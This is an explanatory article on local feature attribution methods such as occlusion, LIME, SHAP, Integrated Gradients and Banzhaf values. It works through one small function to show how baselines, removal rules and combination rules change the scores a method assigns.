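# Local feature attribution: how explanation methods divide a prediction among its inputs, and the frameworks that unify them

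## What a local feature attribution is

Local feature attribution is a family of methods that explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for its contribution. The features might be a patient's symptoms or the pixels of a photograph, and the prediction is a number, such as the probability that the patient has the flu. A positive score means the feature raised that number, and a negative score means the feature lowered it. Developers use the scores to look for faults in a model, and products can use them to explain a recommendation to a doctor or a customer. Dozens of methods exist, and they often give different scores for the same prediction.

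*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses the example of a passenger on the Titanic. A simple classifier starts from a 32% chance of survival for any passenger and predicts 67% for an adult woman travelling third class. Her sex accounts for all of the increase, while her class and, slightly, her being an adult lower the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced a method called LIME, uses the example of a flu diagnosis. For one patient, LIME lists a few symptoms with their weights. Sneezing and headache are evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue is evidence against it. A doctor who knows that one of these weights makes no medical sense has a reason to distrust the prediction.

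### The model, the input and the scores

The trained model f is fixed, and x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the one input being explained. The output f(x) must be a single number, so for a classifier with many classes, the user picks a class and explains the model's score for it. The user also picks a scale. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the raw score that the model computes before converting scores into probabilities. The Titanic classifier is easy to explain on a logarithmic scale because its prediction there is a sum of one part per feature, but those parts do not add up to the prediction on the probability scale.

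A local attribution is a list of numbers a₁, …, aₙ, one per feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines aᵢ as the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction, relative to a second input that serves as the point of comparison. This definition fixes the form of an attribution, but "contribution" has no agreed meaning, and each attribution method is in effect a proposal for one.

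The scores describe how f behaves, which may not match how the world works. If a hospital's model has learned to rely on patient identification numbers to predict disease, a correct attribution gives those numbers a high score, even though they don't cause disease.

### Local scores and global importance

"Local" means that the scores belong to one input. A global importance score describes how much a feature matters to the model over a whole population of inputs, and the two can differ even in a very simple model. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, use the example f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, with both features uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Globally, x₂ is more important because its coefficient is larger in magnitude. For the input (½, ⅓), however, each feature's contribution is its coefficient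 times its distance from its average, which gives 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The features therefore matter equally for this input, which the coefficients alone would not show. Their contributions cancel, so the prediction equals the model's average prediction, 4.

In a linear model, a given value of x₁ contributes the same amount whatever the value of x₂. When features interact, the contribution can depend on the other features, so a value that matters a great deal in one input can be irrelevant in another. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature that is important globally may be unimportant for a particular prediction, and vice versa.

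Users often build global scores out of local ones. *φ-Table* (2025) describes the common way to do this with SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory. Users compute the local scores for a sample of inputs, then rank the features by the average absolute value of their scores. A feature that raises half of the predictions by 1 and lowers the other half by 1 gets the same global score as a feature that always raises them by 1, so there is good reason to keep the local scores.

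### Explaining a model afterwards, or building a readable one

Attribution methods are post-hoc, meaning that the user applies them to a trained model, which its developers may have built for accuracy alone. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* contrasts them with models that are interpretable by design, where the learning algorithm always produces a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that a simple model is its own best explanation. Their method is for models too complex to explain themselves, such as deep networks and ensembles, which combine many smaller models.

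*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that post-hoc explanations of opaque models in medicine and criminal justice are likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do serious harm, and that developers should build interpretable models instead. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, by contrast, stress the convenience of a general explanation method. If a hospital replaces its classifier with a better one of a different type, the same method still works, and staff need not learn to read a new kind of explanation. Even a model with a simple form can be hard to follow, as Ribeiro and colleagues note of linear models with hundreds of active features.

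Rudin's objection concerns which models people should deploy. It doesn't solve the attribution problem, because a perfectly readable model can still have no obvious attribution. Sarpong and Commey distinguish interpretability from attribution. They define interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure, and attribution as the narrower task of splitting one prediction into a part for each feature. The function in the worked example below fits on one line, but a reader can understand every symbol in it and still not know how to split its output.

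### What a method needs to see

Methods also differ in how much access to the model they require. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs. It changes the input, runs the model again and records how the output changes, so it works on any model, including one that can be reached only through a company's interface. LIME and the general versions of SHAP are model-agnostic. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) contrasts such methods with model-specific ones, which depend on the internal structure of a particular architecture.

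Many model-specific methods, such as Integrated Gradients, proposed by Sundararajan and colleagues, use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. Others pass the output score backwards through a neural network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, uses the structure of the trees. *TaylorPODA* (Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos, 2025) lists both TreeSHAP and Integrated Gradients among the local methods that need a model's internals.

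Access to a model's internals can make explanations much faster to compute. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that Integrated Gradients needs between 20 and 300 gradient computations for one explanation. A method that switches on the features of a 100-by-100-pixel image one at a time needs 10,000 runs of the model for a single ordering of the pixels, and there are far too many possible orderings to try them all. Access can also change the scores, as the worked example will show.

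### Baselines, coalitions and masked outputs

To say what a feature contributed, we need to know what would have happened without it. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this to how people ordinarily assign blame, by comparing what happened with a situation in which the cause was absent. The baseline b is an input that represents this absence, or "no information". For a network that recognises objects, they suggest an entirely black image. The attributions then explain the difference f(x) − f(b), and when f(b) is close to zero, we can read them as a division of the output itself.

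A coalition S is a set of features that the method treats as present, with all other features treated as absent. The term comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group of players should divide what they have earned together. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the earnings. With n features there are 2ⁿ coalitions, ranging from the empty set (the baseline) to the set of all features (the full input). Three features give 8 coalitions, and thirty give more than a billion.

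The masked output v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. Most models cannot process an input with gaps, so the method must fill in the absent features, either with fixed baseline values or by averaging over values they might take. This choice affects the scores. In the worked example, each absent feature takes its baseline value.

The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S that does not contain it is v(S with i) − v(S), the change in the output when feature i joins. A feature has one marginal contribution for every coalition it could join, and their values can differ.

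### A function to work with

One small function can carry all of these definitions:

f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₃ + 6x₁²x₂

The input is x = (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is b = (0, 0, 0). The output is 0 at the baseline and 3 + 2 + 6 = 11 at the input, so the difference to attribute is 11. There are eight masked outputs.

| Features present (S) | Input to the model | Masked output v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
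| {1} | (1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| {2} | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| {3} | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1, 0) | 9 |
| {1, 3} | (1, 0, 1) | 5 |
| {2, 3} | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (1, 1, 1) | 11 |

Feature 3 is easy to score. It raises the output by 2 whichever coalition it joins, so its score should surely be 2. Feature 1 adds 3 when feature 2 is absent and 9 when feature 2 is present. Feature 2 adds 6 when feature 1 is present and nothing otherwise.

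Thus 3 units clearly belong to feature 1 and 2 to feature 3, which leaves 6 of the 11. Those 6 appear only when features 1 and 2 are both present. If we switch on feature 1 and then feature 2, the output rises by 3 and then by 6, so the 6 seems to come from feature 2. If we switch on feature 2 first, the output doesn't change until feature 1 adds 9, so the same 6 seems to come from feature 1. The function doesn't specify an order, so it gives no reason to prefer either attribution.

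One could split the 6 equally. Štrumbelj and Kononenko defend this on the ground that the joint effect would not exist if either feature were missing, which makes the two equally responsible. Someone else might object that x₁ enters the term squared and x₂ does not, and propose 4 units for feature 1 and 2 for feature 2. These are the candidates so far:

| What happens to the 6 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
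|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to feature 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| All to feature 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| Equal halves | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| Two parts to one, following the powers | 7 | 2 | 2 | 11 |

All four lists account for the output exactly, but feature 2 is the most important feature in one and gets zero in another. A user who saw only one list would not know that the others were possible. More information about the model would not help, since its full formula is already given.

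The split that follows the powers also shows how access to the model can matter. Replacing x₁² with x₁ in the formula leaves all eight masked outputs the same, because 1 squared is 1 and 0 squared is 0. A method that uses only these masked outputs must therefore give both functions the same scores. But their gradients differ at the input (1, 1, 1), where the rate of change in the direction of x₁ is 15 for the original function and 9 for the altered one.

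Established methods disagree in this way. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the entire output of 1 to the first number because it limits the result. The Shapley value, the rule from game theory that SHAP is based on, gives each number ½. Although Sundararajan and colleagues invented Integrated Gradients, they call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

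Attribution methods can disagree more when a larger group of features acts together. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, imagine a model that recognises study rooms. A book in the picture adds 3 to the score by itself, and a desk, a lamp and a book together add another 2. When all three objects are present, the Shapley value gives the book 3⅔, which is its own 3 plus a third of the joint effect. Occlusion, which hides one object at a time and records the drop in the output, gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each. These scores sum to 9, although the model's output is 5. This is a defect if the user wants to divide the output among the objects, but not if they want to know how much the output would fall without the book.

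### A short history

The first general methods removed one feature at a time. In 2008, two groups (Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko; Lemaire and colleagues) scored a feature by the difference between the prediction and the average prediction when that feature's value varies. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed in 2010 how this fails for the logical expression "1 OR 1": hiding either value leaves the result at 1, so both values score zero even though together they determine the result. They instead considered every subset of features and combined the results with the Shapley value, which dates from 1953, using random sampling to keep the computation feasible. For images, Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), moved a grey square across a picture and measured how far the probability of the correct class fell, a procedure now known as occlusion. LIME (2016)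 fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates f near the input, and takes the scores from its coefficients. Two more methods appeared in 2017: SHAP, with which Lundberg and Lee placed six existing methods in a single class, and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2020) used the Taylor expansion, which rewrites a function as a sum of terms, some with a single feature and others with several, to relate attribution methods to one another. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) extended the account to fourteen methods, and the 2023 paper with the study-room example, published in its final form in 2024, recast each of the fourteen as a rule for distributing such terms among the features.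 Tang and colleagues have since used the same framework to design a new method that lets the user tune how the features divide their joint effects.

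## How a feature is removed: baselines, marginal and conditional averages

The worked example replaced each absent feature with zero, which is an instance of one of three common rules. These rules can produce different masked outputs for the same model and input, and when they do, the scores also differ, however the method divides the total.

### Three stand-ins for an absent feature

Write x_S for the values of the features in coalition S, and R for the remaining features, which the method treats as absent. The simplest rule fills in R from a fixed baseline b:

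v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

The marginal rule uses a reference dataset, often the training data, in place of a single baseline. It takes the absent values from each row in turn, runs the model on each mixture and averages the outputs. With X as a randomly chosen row and E as the average over rows, the formula is:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

The absent values all come from one row, so they fit with one another, but they may not fit with x_S. ("Marginal" is a statistician's term here and has nothing to do with the marginal contributions defined earlier.)

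The conditional rule averages only over rows that match the input on the features present:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

This is the output that someone who knew only the values in S would expect from the model.

The three rules give different results for the earlier function f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₃ + 6x₁²x₂ when half the rows in the dataset are (0, 0, 0), half are (1, 1, 1), and only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1.

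| Rule | Inputs the model runs on | v({1}) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Marginal average | (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), equally weighted | 7 |
| Conditional average | (1, 1, 1) only | 11 |

The conditional average reaches the full output of 11 with only x₁ known because, in this dataset, x₁ = 1 guarantees that the other two features are also 1. As Sarpong and Commey note, the marginal and conditional averages would be equal if the features were statistically independent, but features in real data seldom are.

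The fixed-baseline and marginal rules are closely related. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. Under the marginal rule, it equals the average of the Shapley values computed with each row of the dataset as the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) therefore call this version "random baseline" Shapley in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*.

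### A feature the model never uses

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a small example in which the marginal and conditional rules produce different attributions. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The average output is ½. For the input (1, 1) the output is 1, which leaves a difference of ½ to attribute.

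| Features present | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | ½ | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 |

The two rules give different values only for the set {2}. Under the marginal rule, x₁ still averages ½ when x₂ is fixed at 1. Adding feature 2 therefore never changes the expected output, and the Shapley values are ½ for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. Under the conditional rule, knowing that x₂ is 1 implies that x₁ is also 1. Whichever feature is added first raises the expected output by ½ and the other adds nothing, so each feature gets ¼, even though feature 2 does not appear in the model's formula.

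### The case for marginal averages

Janzing and colleagues regard the credit for x₂ as a mistake. They distinguish a person's actual weight from the number entered in the model's weight field. A person's actual characteristics influence one another or share causes, but the only causal relation that matters inside the computer is that the entered numbers determine the output. Typing a different weight into the form does not change the height, so to find out what one entry does, we set it and let the other entries vary as they normally would. The result is the marginal average, which many authors call "interventional" because we set the entry ourselves.

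Janzing and colleagues challenge SHAP directly. They point out that Lundberg and Lee defined it with conditional averages and used marginal averages as a convenient approximation. They argue that the marginal averages are the right quantity, and that trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately makes it worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi object to justifying Shapley scores on the grounds that the Shapley value is the only rule with certain desirable properties. The value is unique only for a given set of masked outputs, and the properties don't determine how to compute those outputs. Different ways of computing them can therefore give the same prediction different Shapley scores, each satisfying the properties. Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrated the problem in practice with a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used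 only three of the ten available features, but the conditional rule gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found that conditional scores can be very fragile when computed by looking up matching rows. If each of a patient's measurements is unique in the dataset, fixing any one of them leaves only the patient's own row. The first feature fixed then accounts for the whole difference from the average, and after averaging over all orders, every feature has the same score, whatever the model does. An analyst can count near matches as matches, but then the scores depend on the threshold for a near match. Better estimates of the conditional average can reduce this problem, but they cannot remove the credit for unused features, which follows from the definition.

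### Unrealistic inputs and the case for conditional averages

Marginal averages also have a drawback, because they can run the model on unrealistic inputs, such as one person's age of five combined with another person's weight of 90 kilograms. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, illustrate this with handwritten digits. They keep some pixels of one digit and fill in the rest from other images, and the results don't look like anything a person would write. The "data manifold" in the title is the region of input space where realistic inputs lie. Fixed baselines often produce inputs outside this region too, such as photographs with black rectangles, which are rare in training data.

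Training does little to constrain a model's outputs at such points, so the model can misclassify a masked input that still contains the relevant features. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls this distortion *missingness bias*. Attributions based on these outputs can mislead a user about how the model treats real inputs.

Frye and colleagues tested how often this happens on data where they knew the right answer. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features followed the opposite value, which made these points outliers. A standard outlier detector found them all. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to those five features. Scores from marginal averages failed this test for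 a quarter of the outliers at minimal noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional scores failed far less often, because the random mixtures used in marginal averaging break the correlations between features and so create outliers themselves.

This is good evidence that marginal averages can go badly wrong, but the setup suited the conditional rule. The task was to detect broken correlations, and Frye and colleagues knew the exact data distribution because they had defined it. With a real dataset, an analyst has to estimate how the absent features depend on the present ones for every coalition. Frye and colleagues propose either training a generative model to fill in the absent features realistically or training a model to predict the masked outputs directly.

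They also defend giving credit to unused features, arguing that a conditional score measures how much the model depends on the information in a feature, whether or not the feature is in the formula. In one experiment, they predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten features and computed how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the original model's conditional scores, averaged over the data, which required no retraining to compute. So when a model fits the data well, conditional scores show which features help predict the outcome.

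### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional scores should depend on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data. Marginal scores are true to the model, while conditional scores are true to the data.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the case for marginal scores with a bank that refuses a loan. The applicant wants to know what to change, and changing a feature that the model ignores will not help. They trained a logistic regression on data from a lending site, ranked each applicant's features by score, and set up to ten of them to their average values, one by one. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal scores than when they followed the conditional ones. This result is close to guaranteed. For a model that is linear in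 the log odds, a feature's marginal score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, and setting the feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly that amount. The experiment confirms that marginal scores describe the model's arithmetic, but not that a real applicant could change one feature and leave the others as they were.

Chen and colleagues use an example from cancer research to show when an explanation should be true to the data. A biologist who wants to know which genes affect the response to a drug has little interest in one particular model, since many models may predict equally well. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso, a type of linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group. Rankings by conditional scores recovered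 more of the 40 genes than rankings by marginal scores, because conditional scores also gave credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had left out. Marginal scores can also spread credit across correlated genes if the Lasso is replaced with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features.

The two sides also draw opposite lessons for fairness. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a conditional score could lead an analyst to believe that a model uses a feature even when the analyst has made sure it does not. Chen and colleagues see the same score as potentially useful, because a model can depend on an excluded characteristic through features that correlate with it. Their mortality model did not use body mass index, but the conditional rule gave body mass index credit because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. They acknowledge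 that one could also find such proxies with a simple correlation analysis. An auditor should use marginal scores to check whether a model uses a protected characteristic as an input, but has reason to look at conditional scores to check whether the model's predictions carry information about that characteristic.

A third approach uses causal relations among the features. If a patient's smoking causes high blood pressure, one might want the score for smoking to include its effect through blood pressure. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes such scores. In its two-feature linear examples, they equal the marginal scores when the features are correlated only because of a common cause, and the conditional scores when the features influence each other. The user must know or assume the causal structure.

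There is no settled practice on which average to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use marginal averages by default. Anyone who runs those releases with the default settings is therefore using marginal averages, probably without knowing that the choice is disputed.

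It is also unclear how much the choice matters to people who read the scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they represent an absent feature. In 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, none of the eight improved the reviewers' performance compared with no explanation, though explanations made them more confident.

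### Choosing a baseline

A fixed baseline avoids the need to model correlations, but someone must choose it, and the choice can change the attributions. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ outputs 1 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), neither feature has any effect until the other is switched to its input value, so the Shapley values are (½, ½). With the baseline (1, 0), feature 1 already has its input value, so feature 2 accounts for the whole increase from 0 to 1 in either order, and the Shapley values are (0, 1). The values sum to 1 in both cases because the output is 0 at both baselines.

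The choice of baseline can also determine which feature gets the 6 disputed units in the longer worked example. If the baseline is (1, 0, 0) instead of (0, 0, 0), feature 2 gets all 6, feature 3 still gets 2 and feature 1 gets nothing. The attributions add up to 8 instead of 11 because the prediction at the baseline already includes the 3 units that feature 1 contributes alone.

Under this rule, a feature that has the same value in the input as in the baseline always scores zero. If the baseline is a black image, the black pixels of a photograph score zero even if the model has recognised a black cat. Conversely, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which compares explanations of the same network from different baselines, warns that an "important" variable may simply be the one furthest from its baseline value.

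Zero is a common baseline but often a poor one. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) uses a linear model with height, weight and gender as features. No person has a height of zero, and whether zero stands for men or women is arbitrary but affects the score for gender. A baseline of average values solves the coding problem, though a person of average height then gets a score of zero for height. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models of physical systems, also recommends an average for quantities such as density that cannot be zero. It advises reporting the baseline with every attribution, because maps from different baselines measure different things and may not even correlate.

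Researchers disagree about whether the model's output should guide the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline for which the model's score is near zero. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject this requirement. They work with a network that finds objects in images and outputs the coordinates of a box around each one. The network outputs boxes even for a black image, and finding an image for which all the coordinates are zero is nearly impossible. They therefore choose the baseline input first and accept whatever the model outputs for it. Any input can serve, as long as the user reads the attribution scores as explaining the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and for the baseline.

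This makes the meaning of the scores clear, but leaves open which baseline to use. Cui and Fan use a black image because zero is the natural reference for pixel values, but a black baseline still gives no credit to the pixels of the black cat. They judge explanations by how closely the scores sum to the difference in output. Integrated Gradients passes that test from any baseline if it is computed with enough steps, so the test can't be used to tell good baselines from bad ones.

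*FRInGe* (2026), a variant of Integrated Gradients from the same month, instead defines the reference point by the model's output. The reference represents "no information" as maximum uncertainty, with the model's probability spread evenly over the classes. This has some appeal for a classifier, since a black image may well produce a confident prediction, but it is less useful for a model that outputs coordinates.

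*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) examines tests that rank attribution methods for images by replacing the pixels each method rates as important with a filler. It found that the ranking depended heavily on the filler. Picard and colleagues wanted a filler that removes the information in the pixels it replaces and still leaves an image that looks normal to the network. None of the existing fillers they tried, including noise, average colours and shuffled pixels, did both, and those that removed more information also produced stranger images. They propose an artificial image optimised so that the network's second-to-last layer shows no activity, which improves the trade-off but ties the baseline to one network. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025) object that constant, averaged and blurred baselines each introduce assumptions about colour, texture or fine detail,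 so they compute a separate baseline for each input.

There is little evidence so far that any one baseline is best. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve baselines on image networks and finds no consistent pattern. On one measure of quality, switching from a baseline of zeros to one of uniform noise raised the score from 0.59 to 0.62 for one network and lowered it from 0.49 to 0.46 for another.

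It may be more productive to choose a baseline by starting with the question the explanation has to answer. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) deals with the reasons a lender gives a rejected applicant. It uses successful applicants as the baselines, so the scores explain why the rejected applicant did worse than they did. That is a sensible comparison for a rejection, while a black image or an all-zeros applicant has no equivalent meaning. Some choice remains, because the paper considers two ways of selecting the successful applicants and notes that the Shapley rule gives no reason to prefer either.

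### Removal as one of three choices

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe an explanation method by three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises each feature's effect. Their framework covers 26 existing methods. Three of them, including KernelSHAP (the model-agnostic implementation of SHAP), fit into it as follows.

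| Method | Removal rule | Behaviour explained | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Set features to zero | One prediction | Change in output when one feature goes |
| LIME for images | Set features to default values, such as grey | One prediction | Coefficients of a fitted linear model |
| KernelSHAP | Marginal average | One prediction | Shapley values |

All three explain a prediction, but other methods in the framework explain the model's error, for one input or a whole dataset. Some methods also remove features without using any of the three rules above. Some of these train a separate model for every subset of features, which avoids fillers, but the explanation then no longer describes a single model. Others blur part of an image. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring does not fully remove anything, since a large object such as a mountain remains visible.

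Covert and colleagues argue that the conditional average is the only removal rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability. In the copied-feature example, anyone who learns that x₂ is 1 can be certain that the output will be 1, yet the marginal average remains ½, which is wrong as a statement about what x₂ reveals. Janzing and colleagues would answer that they use the marginal average to measure what happens when someone sets x₂ and leaves x₁ alone, not what x₂ reveals.

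The three choices are independent, so a researcher can combine any removal rule with any summary. Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods this way. Occlusion and KernelSHAP differ in both their removal rule and their summary, so when they give different scores for the same prediction, a user cannot tell which difference is responsible. To compare two summaries, a researcher has to apply both to the same masked outputs.

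## Occlusion and the Shapley value

We can compute occlusion scores, Shapley values and Banzhaf values for f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₃ + 6x₁²x₂ from the same eight masked outputs. Any differences between the three methods' scores come only from how they combine those outputs.

### Occlusion

Occlusion starts from the full input, removes one feature and records how far the output falls. If N is the set of all features, the score is:

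aᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

Removing feature 1 alone takes the output from 11 to 2, a drop of 9. Removing feature 2 alone takes it to 5, a drop of 6, and removing feature 3 alone takes it to 9, a drop of 2. The scores (9, 6, 2) sum to 17, although there are only 11 units to attribute. Features 1 and 2 jointly produce 6 units, and removing either feature eliminates all 6, so occlusion counts them twice.

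The reverse procedure, adding each feature alone to the baseline, gives (3, 0, 2). These scores sum to only 5 because no single feature can produce the joint 6. Occlusion overcounts when an effect requires several features together, but it can also undercount when one feature can replace another. In the earlier example "1 OR 1", either value is enough by itself, so both score zero.

The advantage of occlusion is that it needs only n + 1 masked outputs for n features. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared it with methods that need more computation, using a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. One test removed the words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the model's probability for its answer fell. Methods that score words by trying many coalitions did better than occlusion with both of the test's ways of removing words. Occlusion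 measures only the effect of removing one word at a time, so it is at a disadvantage in a test that removes several together.

### Adding features in every order

To compute Shapley values, we start from the baseline and add the features one at a time in some order, recording each marginal contribution. We then do the same for every other order and average the results. Three features have six orders:

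| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| Average | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |

Every row sums to 11 because each step starts from the output where the previous step ended, so the averages also sum to 11. The joint 6 goes to whichever of features 1 and 2 comes later. Each comes later in half of the orderings, so each gets 3 of the 6 on average.

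In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) tested whether people find this division natural. They showed 34 people a small decision tree for the risk of a disease. The average risk was 20, and a patient with both a fever and a cough had a risk of 80. When asked to divide the extra 60 points between the two symptoms, participants most often split them equally. Fewer gave more to fever, which comes first in the tree, and fewer still gave more to cough. This is modest support for the Shapley value, since the two symptoms play identical roles in the example, which makes an equal split the obvious answer. The study doesn't show how people would divide a term like 6x₁²x₂.

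### The coalition formula

Many orders lead to the same marginal contribution, so we can group them. The Shapley value of feature i is a sum over all coalitions S that do not contain i:

aᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The weight in the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of n! orders in all. For feature 1 of the worked example, the calculation is:

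| Coalition S | Weight | Marginal contribution | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 3 | 1 |
| {2} | 1/6 | 9 | 1½ |
| {3} | 1/6 | 3 | ½ |
| {2, 3} | 1/3 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 1 | | 6 |

The two coalitions with one member have a combined weight of 1/3, the same as the empty coalition and the full pair. In general, each coalition size has a total weight of 1/n, because feature i is equally likely to take any position in the order. The coalitions of each size share that total, so individual weights can be very unequal. With 20 features, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/20, while each of the 92,378 coalitions with nine members has a weight of about one in 1.8 million.

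### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value drops these weights and takes the plain average of a feature's marginal contributions over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions of the other features. In the worked example, the marginal contributions of feature 1 are 3, 9, 3 and 9, which average 6. Feature 2's are 0, 6, 0 and 6, which average 3, and feature 3 always adds 2. The Banzhaf values are therefore (6, 3, 2), the same as the Shapley values.

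The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree here because the only joint effect involves two features. Feature 1 is credited with this effect when feature 2 is already present, which is the case in half of the orders and half of the coalitions. The two values can differ only when three or more features interact. In the study-room example, a desk, a lamp and a book together add 2 to the model's output. The book is credited with this effect only if the desk and lamp are already present. It comes last of the three in 1/3 of the orders, but only 1/4 of the coalitions it could join contain both of the others. Each object therefore receives ⅔ under the Shapley value and ½ under the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf shares add up to 1½, which leaves half a unit of the joint effect unassigned.

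Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, place both rules in a larger family of methods that average a feature's marginal contributions with weights that depend only on coalition size. Occlusion also belongs to this family and puts all its weight on the largest coalition. Choosing among the three means deciding how many other features should be present when we measure what a feature adds.

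### The cost of exact values

Shapley and Banzhaf values both require all 2ⁿ masked outputs if we know nothing about the model's structure. With 20 features, that is just over a million. If each masked output is a marginal average over 100 rows of data, the model must run about 105 million times to explain one prediction.

*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) measured how 100 adjectives affect the answers of language models. Computing exact Shapley values would have required 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions per question, so the study sampled 200 coalitions for each of 285 questions, which still took 57,000 calls per model. An analyst with this many features can either estimate the values from a sample or use a model whose structure makes them faster to compute.

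### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimate uses a random sample of the orders. For each sampled order, we switch on the features one at a time and record how much the output changes, which gives one marginal contribution per feature. We then average each feature's contributions over the sample. Each order requires n + 1 masked outputs. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) recommends storing these outputs, because different orders often pass through the same coalitions. For example, the six orders above pass through 24 coalitions, of which only eight are distinct.

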